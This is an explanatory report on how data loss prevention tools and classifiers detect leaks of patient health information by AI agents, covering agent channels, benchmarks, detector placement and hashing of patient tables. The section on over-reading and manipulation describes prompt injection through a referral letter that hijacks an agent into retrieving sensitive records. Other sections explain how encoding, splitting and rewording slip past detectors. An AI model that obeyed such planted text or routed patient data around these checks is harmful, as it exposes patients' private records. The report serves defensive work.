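# Detecting Leaks of Patient Data by AI Agents in Healthcare

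## Patient data, AI agents and where leak detectors sit

Hospitals and health insurers have begun to give AI agents access to patient records. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a record search, an email client or a web request. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) reports that in clinical settings these tools can retrieve laboratory results, manage medication orders and update charts. Much of the data they handle is protected health information (PHI), the US legal term for health information that can be linked to a particular person and is held by a healthcare provider, an insurer or one of their contractors.

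The usual safeguard against leaks is data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects data being used, stored or sent out of an organization, and logs, warns about or blocks whatever it classes as sensitive. It relies mainly on three methods. Pattern matching finds data by its written form, such as the nine digits of a Social Security number. Exact-data fingerprinting compares outgoing text with scrambled copies of real values, such as the names in a hospital's patient list. Classifiers are trained models that label words or whole texts as sensitive or not.

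DLP was developed with employees in mind. Microsoft, which sells a DLP product called Purview, describes the aim as keeping users from sharing sensitive data with people who shouldn't have it. An AI agent moves data along more paths than an employee sending email does, and it often rewrites the data on the way. It is an open question how much of that movement the three methods still catch.

### How common agents are

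Imprivata, a vendor of access-management software, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US healthcare leaders who oversee identity security, AI strategy or both. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports that 28% said their organization had already deployed AI agents, 44% said it was running pilots or tests, and another 21% expected it to deploy agents within a year.

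Imprivata sells a remedy for unsupervised agents, so its figures deserve some caution, especially the headline one. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported that 72% of the leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, adds "at least sometimes", and TechTarget uses "occasionally". So this happens at least occasionally in roughly seven out of ten organizations, but the figure doesn't measure what share of agents lack approval.

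Wolters Kluwer (2026) separately surveyed healthcare professionals and administrators about unauthorized AI tools of any kind. Of the respondents, 40% had come across one at work and nearly 20% had used one. The two surveys' results are compatible because leaders in the other survey answered about their organizations, while these respondents answered about their own experience.

Unapproved agents matter for leak detection because a security team can't put a detector in front of an agent it doesn't know about. In the Imprivata survey, 37% of leaders said their organization assigned identities and permissions to agents in an ad hoc or unapproved way. Even so, 86% were confident that they could see, or would soon be able to see, what their agents were doing.

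### One booking, seven channels

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to book a follow-up visit for a patient, Ms. Reyes, who takes medication for high blood pressure and had treatment for depression some years ago. The agent reads her record, passes the insurance check to a second agent, which calls the insurer's online service, and then writes a confirmation. A channel is any path by which an agent's data travels, and even this small job uses seven:

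1. Tool input: the agent sends Ms. Reyes's name and record number to the record search. Later the second agent sends her member number and the type of visit to the insurer.
2. Tool output: the record system returns her chart, most of which has no bearing on a booking. The insurer's service returns a yes or no on coverage.
3. Message to another agent: the first agent describes the insurance check to the second, with as much background as it happens to include.
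4. Shared memory: both agents keep notes in a common store, which may outlast the task.
5. Logs: the software that runs the agents records each step, sometimes with the full text.
6. Files: the agent saves a confirmation letter.
7. Final answer: the clinic gets back a date, a time and a place.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for systems of several agents, and it uses the same seven channels. It also describes a case much like this booking, from an audit of real healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. A reviewer who looked only at the confirmation would have missed the leak. This seems to be the normal pattern, since messages between agents leaked about two and a half times as often as final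 answers in the benchmark's tests. In *AgentSCOPE* (2026), which traces information across every boundary of a workflow, most violations in seven models also arose at intermediate stages.

El Yagoubi and colleagues apply data minimization, the principle that each agent should get only what its part of the task requires, even among trusted parties. They therefore count a message between two of the clinic's own agents as a leak if it contains patient data the recipient doesn't need. They also argue that messages and memory persist in storage, where an infrastructure provider or an intruder may reach them. Logs carry the same risk. In *SoK*, a review of privacy in healthcare language models, Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) describe engineers who keep patient identifiers in debugging output for convenience while they prepare clinical data. Still, a chart in a stranger's inbox is a much greater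 harm than a chart in the wrong log, and a single leak rate that combines them hides the difference.

### Where a detector can stand

DLP vendors tend to sort their products by the state of the data. Trellix, for example, separates data in use (what people do on their own computers, such as printing or copying to a USB drive), data in motion (live network traffic) and data at rest (file shares and databases). Agents make two further detector positions important. A model gateway is a server through which an organization's programs send prompts to a language model and receive its replies. A tool-call check sits between the agent and a tool and runs before the tool does.

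The table below shows what each position covers in the booking, assuming that the agents run on a server and not on somebody's laptop.

| Position | What it inspects | What it covers in the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | A person's copying, printing, saving and uploading | What staff do with the final answer or the letter |
| Browser | Text that a person types or pastes into a website | The original request, if staff type it into a web page |
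| Mail gateway | New emails and their attachments | The confirmation and the letter, if they go by email |
| Cloud storage | Files, both old and new | The saved letter; logs and memory only if the clinic keeps them there in readable form |
| Model gateway | Prompts and replies | The chart and the message between agents, once they enter a prompt; proposed tool calls; the final answer |
| Tool call | The content and destination of each call, and its result if the check runs both ways | The record search and the request to the insurer |

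The older detector positions cover the start and end of an agent's job but little of the middle. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* describes policies for its AI services that are separate from those for mail, storage and chat. Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations* warns that these policies leave a gap. They control only what happens inside the AI service, so an organization also needs policies for what happens afterwards on the user's device and in the browser.

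Some of the older detector positions now apply to agents as well. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that administrators could bring autonomous agents with their own IDs under the DLP policies that already cover employees in mail, SharePoint and Teams. That would help with an emailed confirmation, but it wouldn't cover the message from the first agent to the second unless that message travelled through one of those services.

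Products made for language models don't necessarily close this gap. El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed output filters (Lakera Guard and Meta's PromptGuard) and guardrail systems (NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's LlamaGuard), which enforce policies at the point where users interact with a system. None of the four products inspected messages between agents or what agents wrote to memory. A model gateway could in principle inspect those messages, since their text has to enter the receiving agent's prompt. But nearly every prompt in a clinic contains patient data for a good reason, so an alert for every prompt containing PHI would be useless.

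A detector also has fewer ways to respond to a match when the sender is an agent working unattended. Purview can show the user a pop-up warning, or block the action and let the user override the block with a written justification, but both responses need a person at the screen. Without one, the remaining options are roughly those in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Data Loss Prevention and Data Security Posture Management in Healthcare* (2026): audit, block, encrypt or quarantine the data before it leaves.

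### Over-reading, mistakes and manipulation

People use "leak" for at least three different events, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An agent may read more than it needs. To book the visit, it might open Ms. Reyes's whole chart, including the old notes on depression, and then write a confirmation that contains only a date and a time. Lee and colleagues use the term "silent access" for cases where an agent retrieves identifiers that never appear in its final answer. Inspecting the answer can't reveal silent access, because a competent answer leaves the identifiers out whether or not the agent fetched them. Detecting it requires either the log of tool calls or a check before each call of whether the task requires the data.

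Over-reading can be legal. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on health privacy, has a minimum necessary standard that generally limits the use and disclosure of PHI to what the purpose needs. But the standard exempts treatment, and hospitals implement it by setting an access level for each staff role rather than reviewing every request. Lee and colleagues therefore present the requirement that each call be necessary as a stricter rule that a hospital may choose to impose on agents, not as a legal test.

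An agent may also send data to the wrong party by mistake, as when the first agent pastes the chart into its message and the second forwards all of it to the insurer. El Yagoubi and colleagues trace such leaks to misconfiguration, the default behavior of agent software and overly helpful models. Half of their 1,000 test scenarios involve no adversary. Tahera and colleagues describe a similar mistake, familiar in hospitals, in which nurses and doctors export record data through informal channels for a shift handover and unintentionally expose identifiers. A detector on the outgoing channel has a fair chance of catching these leaks, because the data does pass through it. The data may be in altered form, though, because language models routinely summarize and rephrase.

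The remaining case is manipulation, usually by prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads as part of its job. A referral letter in Ms. Reyes's chart could carry such text. Bettelheim reports experts' concern that an outsider could use this method to take over an agent under a physician's supervision and look up sensitive information. El Yagoubi and colleagues separate adversaries who can only influence what an agent reads from stronger ones who control a tool or one of the agents. Both kinds have some control over the channel and wording of a leak, which are left to chance when the leak is accidental. A detector's score on accidental leaks therefore probably overstates how well it would catch deliberate ones.

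### Why the recipient matters

A clinic has to send out patient records to stay open, whereas a company can forbid its staff to email credit card numbers with little loss. A patient's blood pressure readings should go to the cardiologist who will see her. Her insurer needs her member number and the type of visit, the clinic's marketing office needs neither, and her employer should receive none of this information. The readings are the same text whether they go to the cardiologist or the employer, so a detector that examines only the text cannot tell the proper message from the leak.

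Privacy researchers describe this with the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting, including who sends it, who receives it and for what purpose. DLP rules can take some account of these norms. One of Microsoft's example rules applies when someone emails 95 Social Security numbers to a recipient outside the organization. But whether a recipient works for the organization is a poor guide to whether they are entitled to the data. The insurer has a right to some of the record even though it is outside the organization, while the organization's own marketing office has no right to any of it.

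To do better, somebody has to write down what each task permits. For *AgentLeak*, pairs of experts rated every field in a scenario's private data on a four-point scale, from definitely required to definitely not required. A typical scenario held 29 fields, of which the task needed three. The raters of the healthcare scenarios agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). *AgentCIScope* (2026), another test of agents, takes its limits on disclosure from the privacy policies that govern each setting, and checks them for agreement across three independent personas. So the needs of a well-specified task can be written down. It is harder for a hospital to have them ready for whatever its staff ask an agent to do, and to get them to wherever the detector sits.

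### Recall, precision and false positives

Once someone has settled which messages are leaks, three numbers describe how well a detector finds them. Imagine that a clinic's agents send 1,000 messages, of which 20 are real leaks, and that the detector produces these results:

| | Real leaks | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

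Recall is the share of real leaks that the detector finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Precision is low despite the 5% false-positive rate because harmless messages outnumber leaks by 49 to one.

Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the base rate, the share of all inspected messages that are real leaks. On a test set in which half the messages are leaks, this same detector's precision rises to 94%. Researchers often use such test sets, so a high precision in a paper may be a poor guide to the detector's precision on a security office's workload.

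A detector's operator can usually trade off recall against false positives by adjusting a threshold. El Yagoubi and colleagues did this with an LLM judge, a language model that assesses whether a text discloses a protected fact, however it is worded. On 200 labeled passages, half of them leaks, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 reduced the false-positive rate from 12.4% to 1.2% and recall from 97.2% to 78.7%.

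What a study counts also matters. Suppose a letter contains ten identifiers and a detector has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently. If the clinic wants to block the letter, the detector needs to find only one identifier, so it will almost never fail. If the clinic wants to remove the identifiers and send the rest, the detector must find all ten, which it will do for only about 60% of such letters.

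## How pattern matching and fingerprinting work, and what they miss by design

Pattern matching and exact-data fingerprinting both examine the characters in a message, not its meaning. So does document fingerprinting, which looks for word sequences from known documents. Vendors publish enough technical detail to predict, before any test, which changes to a text each method can tolerate.

### Pattern matching

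Suppose the clinic has a rule for Social Security numbers. The rule runs in four steps:

1. A regular expression, which is a formula for a sequence of characters, picks out candidates. Here it accepts nine digits in a row, or groups of three, two and four digits with dashes or spaces between them.
2. A validity check discards candidates that can't be real numbers.
3. The software searches the text around each candidate for supporting evidence, such as the keyword "SSN".
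4. The software counts the matches, and the rule takes effect only if the count reaches a threshold.

Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains how Purview combines these steps. Purview gives each match a low, medium or high confidence level, depending on how much supporting evidence lies within a set distance of it. The evidence must fit entirely within that distance, so in Microsoft's example, a name that straddles the edge of a 250-character window doesn't count.

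For Social Security numbers the validity check is weak, because they have no check digit (a final digit calculated from the others). Only a few structural rules remain. The Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* lists them: the first three digits are never 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, the middle two are never 00, and the last four are never 0000. The share of random nine-digit numbers that satisfy all three rules is

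0.898 × 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.889

or about 89%. If a clinic's messages contain 1,000 random nine-digit invoice numbers, some 890 of them could pass for Social Security numbers. Software could once check more than this, because the agency tied the first three digits to a state and published which combinations it had issued. It began assigning numbers at random in June 2011 and froze the list.

Canada's social insurance number also has nine digits, but the last is a check digit. *North American Personal Identity*, a reference page from the DLP vendor Skyhigh Security, requires every candidate to pass the Luhn formula, and Microsoft's *Canada social insurance number* lists a checksum too. The Luhn formula doubles every second digit, adds up the resulting digits and accepts the number only if the total is a multiple of ten. Exactly one final digit works for any first eight, so the formula passes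 one random number in ten. The same 1,000 invoice numbers would therefore produce about 100 candidates.

Nine digits alone are weak evidence of a Social Security number, so detection depends mostly on a nearby keyword. Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)* lists a dozen terms, including "SSN", "Soc Sec" and "social security number", and Purview requires one of them within 300 characters of the number at every confidence level. This detector therefore misses a one-line message in which an agent writes only a patient's name and nine unlabeled digits.

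The confidence level also depends on when the agency issued the number. A number that fits the pre-2011 ranges can get high or medium confidence, but one that fits only the newer rules gets low confidence. Nearly all patients at a children's hospital were born after the change, so a rule that ignores low-confidence matches will miss many of their numbers.

Medical record numbers are even harder to match because they have no national format. Each hospital or record system issues its own, and one may use seven digits while another uses eight or adds a letter. Microsoft's *Create exact data match sensitive information type/rule package* tells organizations to write their own pattern when none of the built-in ones fits. A pattern for any eight digits will also match order numbers, phone numbers without an area code or separators, and dates such as 12052026, so the rule again depends on a nearby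 keyword like "MRN".

Diagnoses have no fixed format, so pattern matching has to rely on a list of terms. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's healthcare guide, such lists cause false alarms because medical terms also appear in marketing material, and they miss leaks when a writer replaces a listed term with a synonym. An agent may well make such a replacement by accident, for example when it puts a chart into plain language for a patient.

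One test gives a rough idea of how well formats alone can identify sensitive documents. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, ran 48 regular expressions on 1,000 synthetic documents. They correctly classified 52% of the documents containing personal identifiers, 87.2% of the harmless documents and none of the 100 medical ones. The zero overstates the patterns' failure, because they were for things like card numbers, Social Security numbers and access keys, and apparently none of them could have produced the label "medical". A clinical note that matched the Social Security pattern would have counted as an error, though a working DLP system would have raised an alarm. Still, these patterns could not detect a diagnosis with no number beside it.

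The count threshold in step 4 can also miss leaks by agents. Microsoft recommends low counts for high-confidence patterns, "say five to 10", and counts of 20 or more for low-confidence ones. These counts make sense for catching an employee who emails a spreadsheet, but a booking agent handles one patient at a time, so a message that leaks Ms. Reyes's number will usually contain only that number. A hospital can set the threshold to one, but then every invoice number that appears near a keyword will trigger an alarm.

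### Exact-data fingerprinting

A hospital can avoid much of this guesswork, because it knows who its patients are. Exact-data fingerprinting checks whether a number belongs to one of them. Purview's version is called exact data match, and two pages, Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* and Microsoft's *Export source data for exact data match based sensitive information types*, describe how it works:

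1. Export. The hospital saves its patient table as a text file. Microsoft's sample file has columns for patient ID, medical record number, first and last name, and Social Security number. A table can have up to 100 million rows and 32 columns.
2. Normalize. An administrator can tell the software to ignore differences in case and separators, so that a number matches with or without its dashes.
3. Salt and hash. A hash function turns any value into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. The salt is a random value that the software mixes in beforehand. Only the hashes go to Microsoft's servers.
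4. Match. In outgoing text, a pattern finds candidates for a primary field, such as the record number. The software hashes each candidate and looks it up in the table. If it finds the value, it compares the nearby text with supporting fields from the same row, such as the surname or date of birth.

The supporting fields are important because a large hospital has so many record numbers that unrelated numbers can match them by chance. Suppose a hospital has 2 million patients with eight-digit record numbers, which is 2% of the 100 million possible. If its messages also contain 10,000 unrelated eight-digit numbers, about 200 of those will match a patient's record number by chance. If the rule also requires the surname from the same row, and that surname appears near an unrelated number one time in 1,000, the expected number of chance matches falls from 200 to 0.2, or one for every 50,000 unrelated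 numbers.

The 1-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and it will be too low for patients whose surnames are common, such as Smith, or are also ordinary words, such as Long or Brown. The calculation also assumes that record numbers are evenly spread, but hospitals often issue them in sequence. If the hospital's numbers fall in the same range as its suppliers' order numbers, there will be more than 200 chance matches before the supporting field is checked. Checking that field still removes nearly all of them, and pattern matching has no comparable check.

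The method misses leaks in which the primary field doesn't appear. Microsoft advises against using names or dates of birth as primary fields. Names have no regular form, and almost every document contains a date. A table of 2 million patients also contains most common names, so a rule based on names alone would match many messages about colleagues and suppliers. To reduce false positives, Microsoft recommends choosing columns with a strong pattern, such as Social Security numbers.

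An agent writing ordinary prose, however, is likely to refer to a patient by name. The sentence "Ms. Reyes had treatment for depression" contains a surname from the table, but the software never looks it up because the sentence has no record number.

The lookup may also miss any value that its initial pattern misses. If a hospital uses Purview's built-in Social Security detector to find primary values, the lookup presumably never checks the table for a number that has no keyword nearby. The hospital can write a looser pattern, and the table will then filter out most of the extra candidates.

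Other misses occur because the table is a copy and goes out of date. Microsoft allows up to five refreshes in 24 hours, but its sample script for automating them runs once a week, at 2 a.m. on Sundays. At a hospital that used the script unchanged, a patient who first registered on a Monday would be missing from the table until the following Sunday. New patients are also the ones whose details an agent is most likely to send to insurers and other clinics.

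Some rows may never be loaded. Microsoft warns that an apostrophe, as in O'Neil, can cause the software to misread where a column ends unless the export puts quotation marks around the name. Its example command allows up to 5% of lines to be malformed. In a table of 2 million patients, as many as 100,000 rows could be bad without stopping the job.

Names and dates vary in ways that normalization doesn't fix. The table may list Katherine where the message has Kate, or a married name where an old letter has the maiden name. Ignoring separators doesn't make "05-05-1960" in the table match "May 5, 1960" in the agent's message, because the remaining characters still differ. A hospital can reduce these missed matches by accepting any one of several supporting fields, or by adding known aliases to the table. Each added field or alias slightly raises the rate of chance matches, but that rate is so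 low to start with that the increase is probably worth it.

### Why a hashed patient table is still sensitive

If there are few possible inputs to a hash function, an attacker can identify the original by hashing all of them and seeing which result matches, even though a good hash function can't be run backward. Edward Felten made this point in a post for the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, using the hash of his own Social Security number as the example. In 2024 FTC staff repeated the warning, which also applies to phone numbers and email addresses.

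There are only 100 million eight-digit record numbers and about 889 million valid Social Security numbers. At ten million hashes a second, a modest rate for one machine, hashing every record number would take ten seconds, and hashing every Social Security number would take about a minute and a half.

A salt prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have it. But the detector must apply the same salt to outgoing text to find matches, so the salt has to exist somewhere in usable form. Purview's tool writes it to a separate file next to the file of hashes. Someone who steals both files can try every record number, as they could without a salt. Spain's data protection authority has pointed out, in guidance summarized by the legal blog Inside Privacy, that re-identification is easier when the attacker knows what kind of value was hashed. In Microsoft's example, the hashed file is called PatientRecords,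 so an attacker would know the values came from patient records.

Microsoft recommends hashing the table on one computer and uploading it from another, so that the readable version is never on a machine with an internet connection. This is sensible, but a hospital that uses exact-data fingerprinting also needs to protect the hashed version, because it is another copy of the patient list.

### Document fingerprinting

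Clinical notes are mostly prose, which a table of identifiers doesn't protect. Document fingerprinting is the corresponding method for prose. It splits a known document into short overlapping sequences and stores a hash of each one. It then splits and hashes outgoing text the same way and counts how many hashes match the stored ones.

*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes an efficient way of doing this and reports on its use in MOSS, a popular plagiarism checker. The method removes spaces and punctuation, converts capitals to lower case, and then hashes every sequence of *k* characters. Because keeping every hash would make the index larger than the documents, it slides a window of *w* hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. The method ignores matches shorter than *k* characters, which screens out common phrases if *k* is large enough. If two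 documents share a passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, they are certain to have a stored hash in common. On random data the method keeps about 2/(*w* + 1) of the hashes. With *k* = 32 and *w* = 19, it stores about a tenth of them and is sure to detect any copied passage of 50 characters or more.

That guarantee applies to copying. Rewording is a different matter, and it is easiest to see why with sequences of words. Take this sentence of 12 words:

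> Reyes takes tablets for high blood pressure and had therapy for depression

It contains eight five-word sequences, starting at words 1 to 8. If an agent replaces "high" (word 5) with "raised" and "therapy" (word 10) with "counseling", the first change alters the sequences that start at words 1 to 5, and the second alters those that start at words 6 to 8. All eight hashes change, but the sentence still discloses the same information.

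Shorter sequences are more likely to survive changes to the text. The same sentence has ten three-word sequences, and four of them remain after the two changes: "Reyes takes tablets", "takes tablets for", "blood pressure and" and "pressure and had". But three of those four could come from almost anyone's chart, so a detector that relies on them will match many notes about other patients.

Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013), in *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, measured this effect on human paraphrases. Online workers had rewritten passages from old books, with instructions to keep the meaning and change the wording. The researchers treated 377 of the passages as confidential and checked whether fingerprints of the originals could pick out the rewritten versions from 2,659 other rewritten passages. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it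 ranks a random confidential text above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Ordinary fingerprinting scored 1 on unaltered copies, but on the paraphrases it scored 0.923 with two-word sequences, 0.847 with three and 0.776 with four.

They then tried a more flexible fingerprint, which allows gaps inside a sequence and sorts its words alphabetically. A replaced word can then fall into a gap, and a change in word order makes no difference. They also threw out any sequence that appeared in a non-confidential document. With three-word sequences and up to six skipped words, the AUC rose to 0.986.

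This improvement makes the index larger and checking slower. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a long text yields about 28 such sequences for every word, where ordinary fingerprinting yields one. Compared with the best ordinary version, the index had about 46 times as many entries for the same amount of text, and checking ran at an eighth of the speed. They considered this speed still fast enough for real-time use.

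These figures can't be applied directly to hospitals. Charts are harder to reword than books because drug names and lab values have few synonyms, but charts are full of stock phrases that make unrelated notes look alike. AUC also isn't the same as recall, so a detector with an AUC of 0.92 may still miss many leaks at a false-positive rate a security team could tolerate.

Another of their tests shows why results from artificial rewording need caution. The researchers tried to replace every third word of short news extracts with a synonym from Microsoft Word, then hid the results in longer articles. If every replacement had succeeded, no four-word sequence could have survived, yet ordinary fingerprinting with four-word sequences scored 0.991. The synonym finder probably left many words unchanged, such as names and words like "the". A language model rewrites text far more thoroughly.

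Microsoft Purview's document fingerprinting is designed around blank forms. A hospital uploads an empty referral form, and Purview then recognizes filled-in copies by the wording they share with it. An organization can store only about 100 of these fingerprints, which is plenty for forms but too few for millions of notes. Fingerprinting also misses password-protected files, files that contain only images and files over 4 MB. An agent can get around a fingerprint unintentionally if it reads a filled-in referral form and reports the diagnosis in its own words, because the report won't contain the form's wording.

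Other products index documents. Skyhigh Security's *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* describes one that stores the text of existing files and can detect parts of it. Like Purview, it requires a percentage of the text to match. Purview administrators can set this from 30% to 90%, and Microsoft suggests raising it if there are too many false alarms and lowering it if there are too many misses. A percentage threshold is better at detecting whole files than short leaks. One sentence from a ten-page chart is about half a percent of the chart, and it is also a small part of the email if the agent puts it in a long one.

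### What survives when an agent changes the text

Pattern matching and exact-data fingerprinting protect identifiers, and document fingerprinting protects wording. None of them protects the underlying facts, which explains most of what each method misses, as the table shows.

| Change to the text | Pattern matching | Exact-data fingerprinting | Document fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Loses the match | Loses the match | Loses the match |
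| Split across messages | Fails if the split cuts the number, removes the keyword or keeps each count low | Fails if the number and its supporting field end up apart | Finds long pieces, unless each is below the required percentage |
| Translated | Finds the format but may lack the keyword | Finds numbers, and names that keep their spelling | Loses nearly everything |
| Reworded | Finds numbers if a keyword remains | Finds numbers if a supporting value remains | Loses most sequences |
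| Summarized | Finds only the identifiers left in | Finds only the identifiers left in | Finds only phrases copied word for word |

Encoding weakens pattern matching and fingerprinting the most. It rewrites text in different characters by a fixed rule, so the recipient can restore the original exactly. But a nine-digit number no longer appears as nine digits, and the hash of an encoded surname has no relation to the hash of the surname. Compression and encryption have the same effect. None of this requires bad intent. Email software routinely encodes attachments, web requests replace spaces and some punctuation with codes, and an agent that calls tools produces encoded text all the time.

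Agents also routinely split patient data across messages. In the booking, the first agent sends Ms. Reyes's record number to the record search, and a later message may contain her name and the reason for her visit. A detector that inspects each message separately never processes the number and the name together, though anyone who receives both messages can easily combine them. Thresholds make this worse, because a rule that needs five matches per message will flag one message about 20 patients but miss 20 messages that are each about a different patient, even though both disclose the same amount.

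Translation usually leaves digits unchanged, and most names too if the alphabet stays the same. But the keywords on Purview's Social Security list are all English, so a letter that spells out "Social Security number" in Spanish may produce no match at any confidence level. A clinic whose agents write to patients in Spanish needs a Spanish keyword list as well. Exact-data fingerprinting handles translation better, provided that the pattern for its primary field doesn't depend on English keywords. Document fingerprinting won't match a translated note to the original.

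Whether these methods can detect a summary depends on what the agent leaves in. A summary for the insurer will probably keep the member number, which exact-data fingerprinting can find. But an agent might tell Ms. Reyes's employer that "the new accountant you asked about has been treated for depression". The employer knows exactly who that is, even though the sentence has no name, number or date and probably shares no long word sequence with her chart. No pattern, patient table or document index could catch it, however well the hospital maintained them.

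These methods therefore work worst when an agent turns records into readable prose, which is what language models are most useful for. They are much better at detecting a table that an agent copies into an email than the agent's explanation of that table.

### Decoding, normalizing and blocking

Before matching, a detector can unpack compressed files, reverse common encodings and run text recognition on images. It can then normalize the result, as Schleimer and colleagues did with spaces, punctuation and capitals. The Cloud Security Alliance's points about AI-era DLP tools include text recognition and support for exact data match. Decoding and normalization are incomplete defenses, but a hospital that skips them will miss leaks that the same rules would otherwise catch.

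The software can't decode everything. Encoded text often has no label, so the software must try each encoding on its list, and sometimes a second one on the result. No list can cover every possible encoding, because a language model can follow a rule that someone just made up. Encryption can't be undone without the key. Each extra attempt also takes time, which matters when the check has to finish before a tool call can go ahead.

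Normalization also creates false matches. A row in a ward table might read "412 55 2026", for a room, a dose and a year, which already fits the spaced form of a Social Security number. If the software also removes commas, slashes and line breaks between digits, it will join many more unrelated figures into nine-digit numbers, and 89% of random nine-digit numbers pass the structural rules. Looser normalization therefore makes a rule depend more on its keyword or patient table to rule out false matches. Exact-data fingerprinting can tolerate much looser normalization than pattern matching because it checks each number against the patient table.

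A hospital can also block whatever the detector can't read, such as a password-protected file or a long string of random-looking characters. This closes a gap, but hospitals have good reasons to send unreadable data. They encrypt messages that contain patient records, and they exchange scans and images that a text detector can't interpret. Tool calls also contain many random-looking strings, such as login tokens and digital signatures. A general block would stop much of this traffic, so the hospital would have to list the destinations that may receive unreadable data, and a leak to one of those destinations would get through. Blocking unreadable data also doesn't stop leaks through translations and summaries, because the detector can read them.

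It helps to inspect data before it is encoded. If an agent passes plain text to a tool and the tool encodes it, a check on the tool call gets the readable version, but a network monitor further along gets the encoded one. Checking the tool call fails if the agent writes and runs its own code, because the encoding may then happen inside the agent's workspace.

A stricter option for narrow tools is to limit what a call can contain. The insurer's service needs a member number and a type of visit, so a check could accept only Ms. Reyes's own number and a visit type from a fixed list. The call would then have no free text that could contain a diagnosis, in any wording or encoding. This check would not work for a referral letter to the cardiologist, which must be free text and include the diagnosis.

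## Classifiers tested on clinical notes

A classifier learns from examples how names appear in clinical writing, so it can mark "Reyes" as a patient's name even in a sentence with no record number. Exact-data fingerprinting misses that case. Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from de-identification, in which a hospital removes identifiers from notes so that researchers can use them. The same software can also detect leaks, but the tasks differ enough that the published scores need to be converted for leak detection.

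### Labeling words and labeling documents

The usual method is token labeling. A small language model labels each token (a word or part of a word) B if it begins an identifier, I if it continues one, and O if it is outside any identifier.

| Ana | Reyes | seen | on | May | 12 | for | headaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-patient | I-patient | O | O | B-date | I-date | O | O |

The model uses the words on both sides of a term to label it, so it can often tell May the month from May the patient. It learns this through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on labeled examples. Labeled examples are scarce because people have to mark the identifiers in real notes. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, addressed this shortage at Stanford by having a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label about 13,000 notes. They then used those notes to train a much smaller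 model that a hospital can run on its own workstations. On 1,381 other notes that human reviewers had checked, Gemini found 95% of patient names and the small model found 88%.

A hospital can also skip the training and prompt a large model directly. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, asks the model to list every identifier in a note and its type. Ordinary software then searches the note for each listed item and discards any that don't appear there.

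Some classifiers give a whole document one label, and Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned a model to do this. Of 100 medical documents, it labeled 68 "medical" and 32 personal or confidential. A DLP system would raise an alarm for any of these labels, so none of the 100 would have passed as safe. The model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless documents, while four commercial models from 2025 flagged between 22% and 63%. The comparison favors the fine-tuned model because it was trained on the categories used in the test.

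A document label describes a text's topic, so it can't distinguish Ms. Reyes's chart from a medical text that identifies nobody. In a second test, for example, three of the commercial models correctly labeled all 100 samples from a public collection of de-identified medical transcriptions as medical. Token labels are more useful in a clinic, where most messages concern medicine, because they show which words identify someone.

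### The Oxford benchmark

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on 3,650 records from one English hospital group. The records were 1,000 general radiology reports, 1,000 reports on tissue samples, and 1,650 scan requests and reports from a specialist database of bone, joint and muscle problems. Two clinicians marked the identifying words in each record and settled disagreements by discussion. The table gives the main results. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is high only when both are high.

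| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician, compared with a senior colleague | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| AnonCAT, fine-tuned on 365 of the records | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.910 |
| GPT-4-0125, prompted with ten examples | 0.924 | 0.874 | 0.898 |

The clinicians' errors were all oversights. When one of them pointed out a word the other had missed, the other always agreed that it was identifying. Even these careful readers missed about one identifying word in 70, and the best software missed one in 20.

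The scores behind these averages vary widely by type of report and type of identifier. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on the tissue reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on the untemplated specialist X-ray reports. Fine-tuning raised AnonCAT's recall on phone numbers from 0.236 to 0.987, because it learned the hospitals' internal extensions, but its recall on names fell from 0.981 to 0.785.

The benchmark's main weakness for leak detection is that it contains hardly any patient names. Only 31 of its 6,901 names belonged to patients or their relatives, and the rest belonged to staff. Azure's recall of 0.976 on names is therefore almost entirely a measure of how well it finds staff names. Microsoft supplied its service free and paid the study's $1,000 computing bill, though Kuo and colleagues report that it had no say in the design or the results.

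The models are also old. Kuo and colleagues ran them between April and June 2024, and GPT-4-0125 is several generations behind current language models.

### Results from 2026

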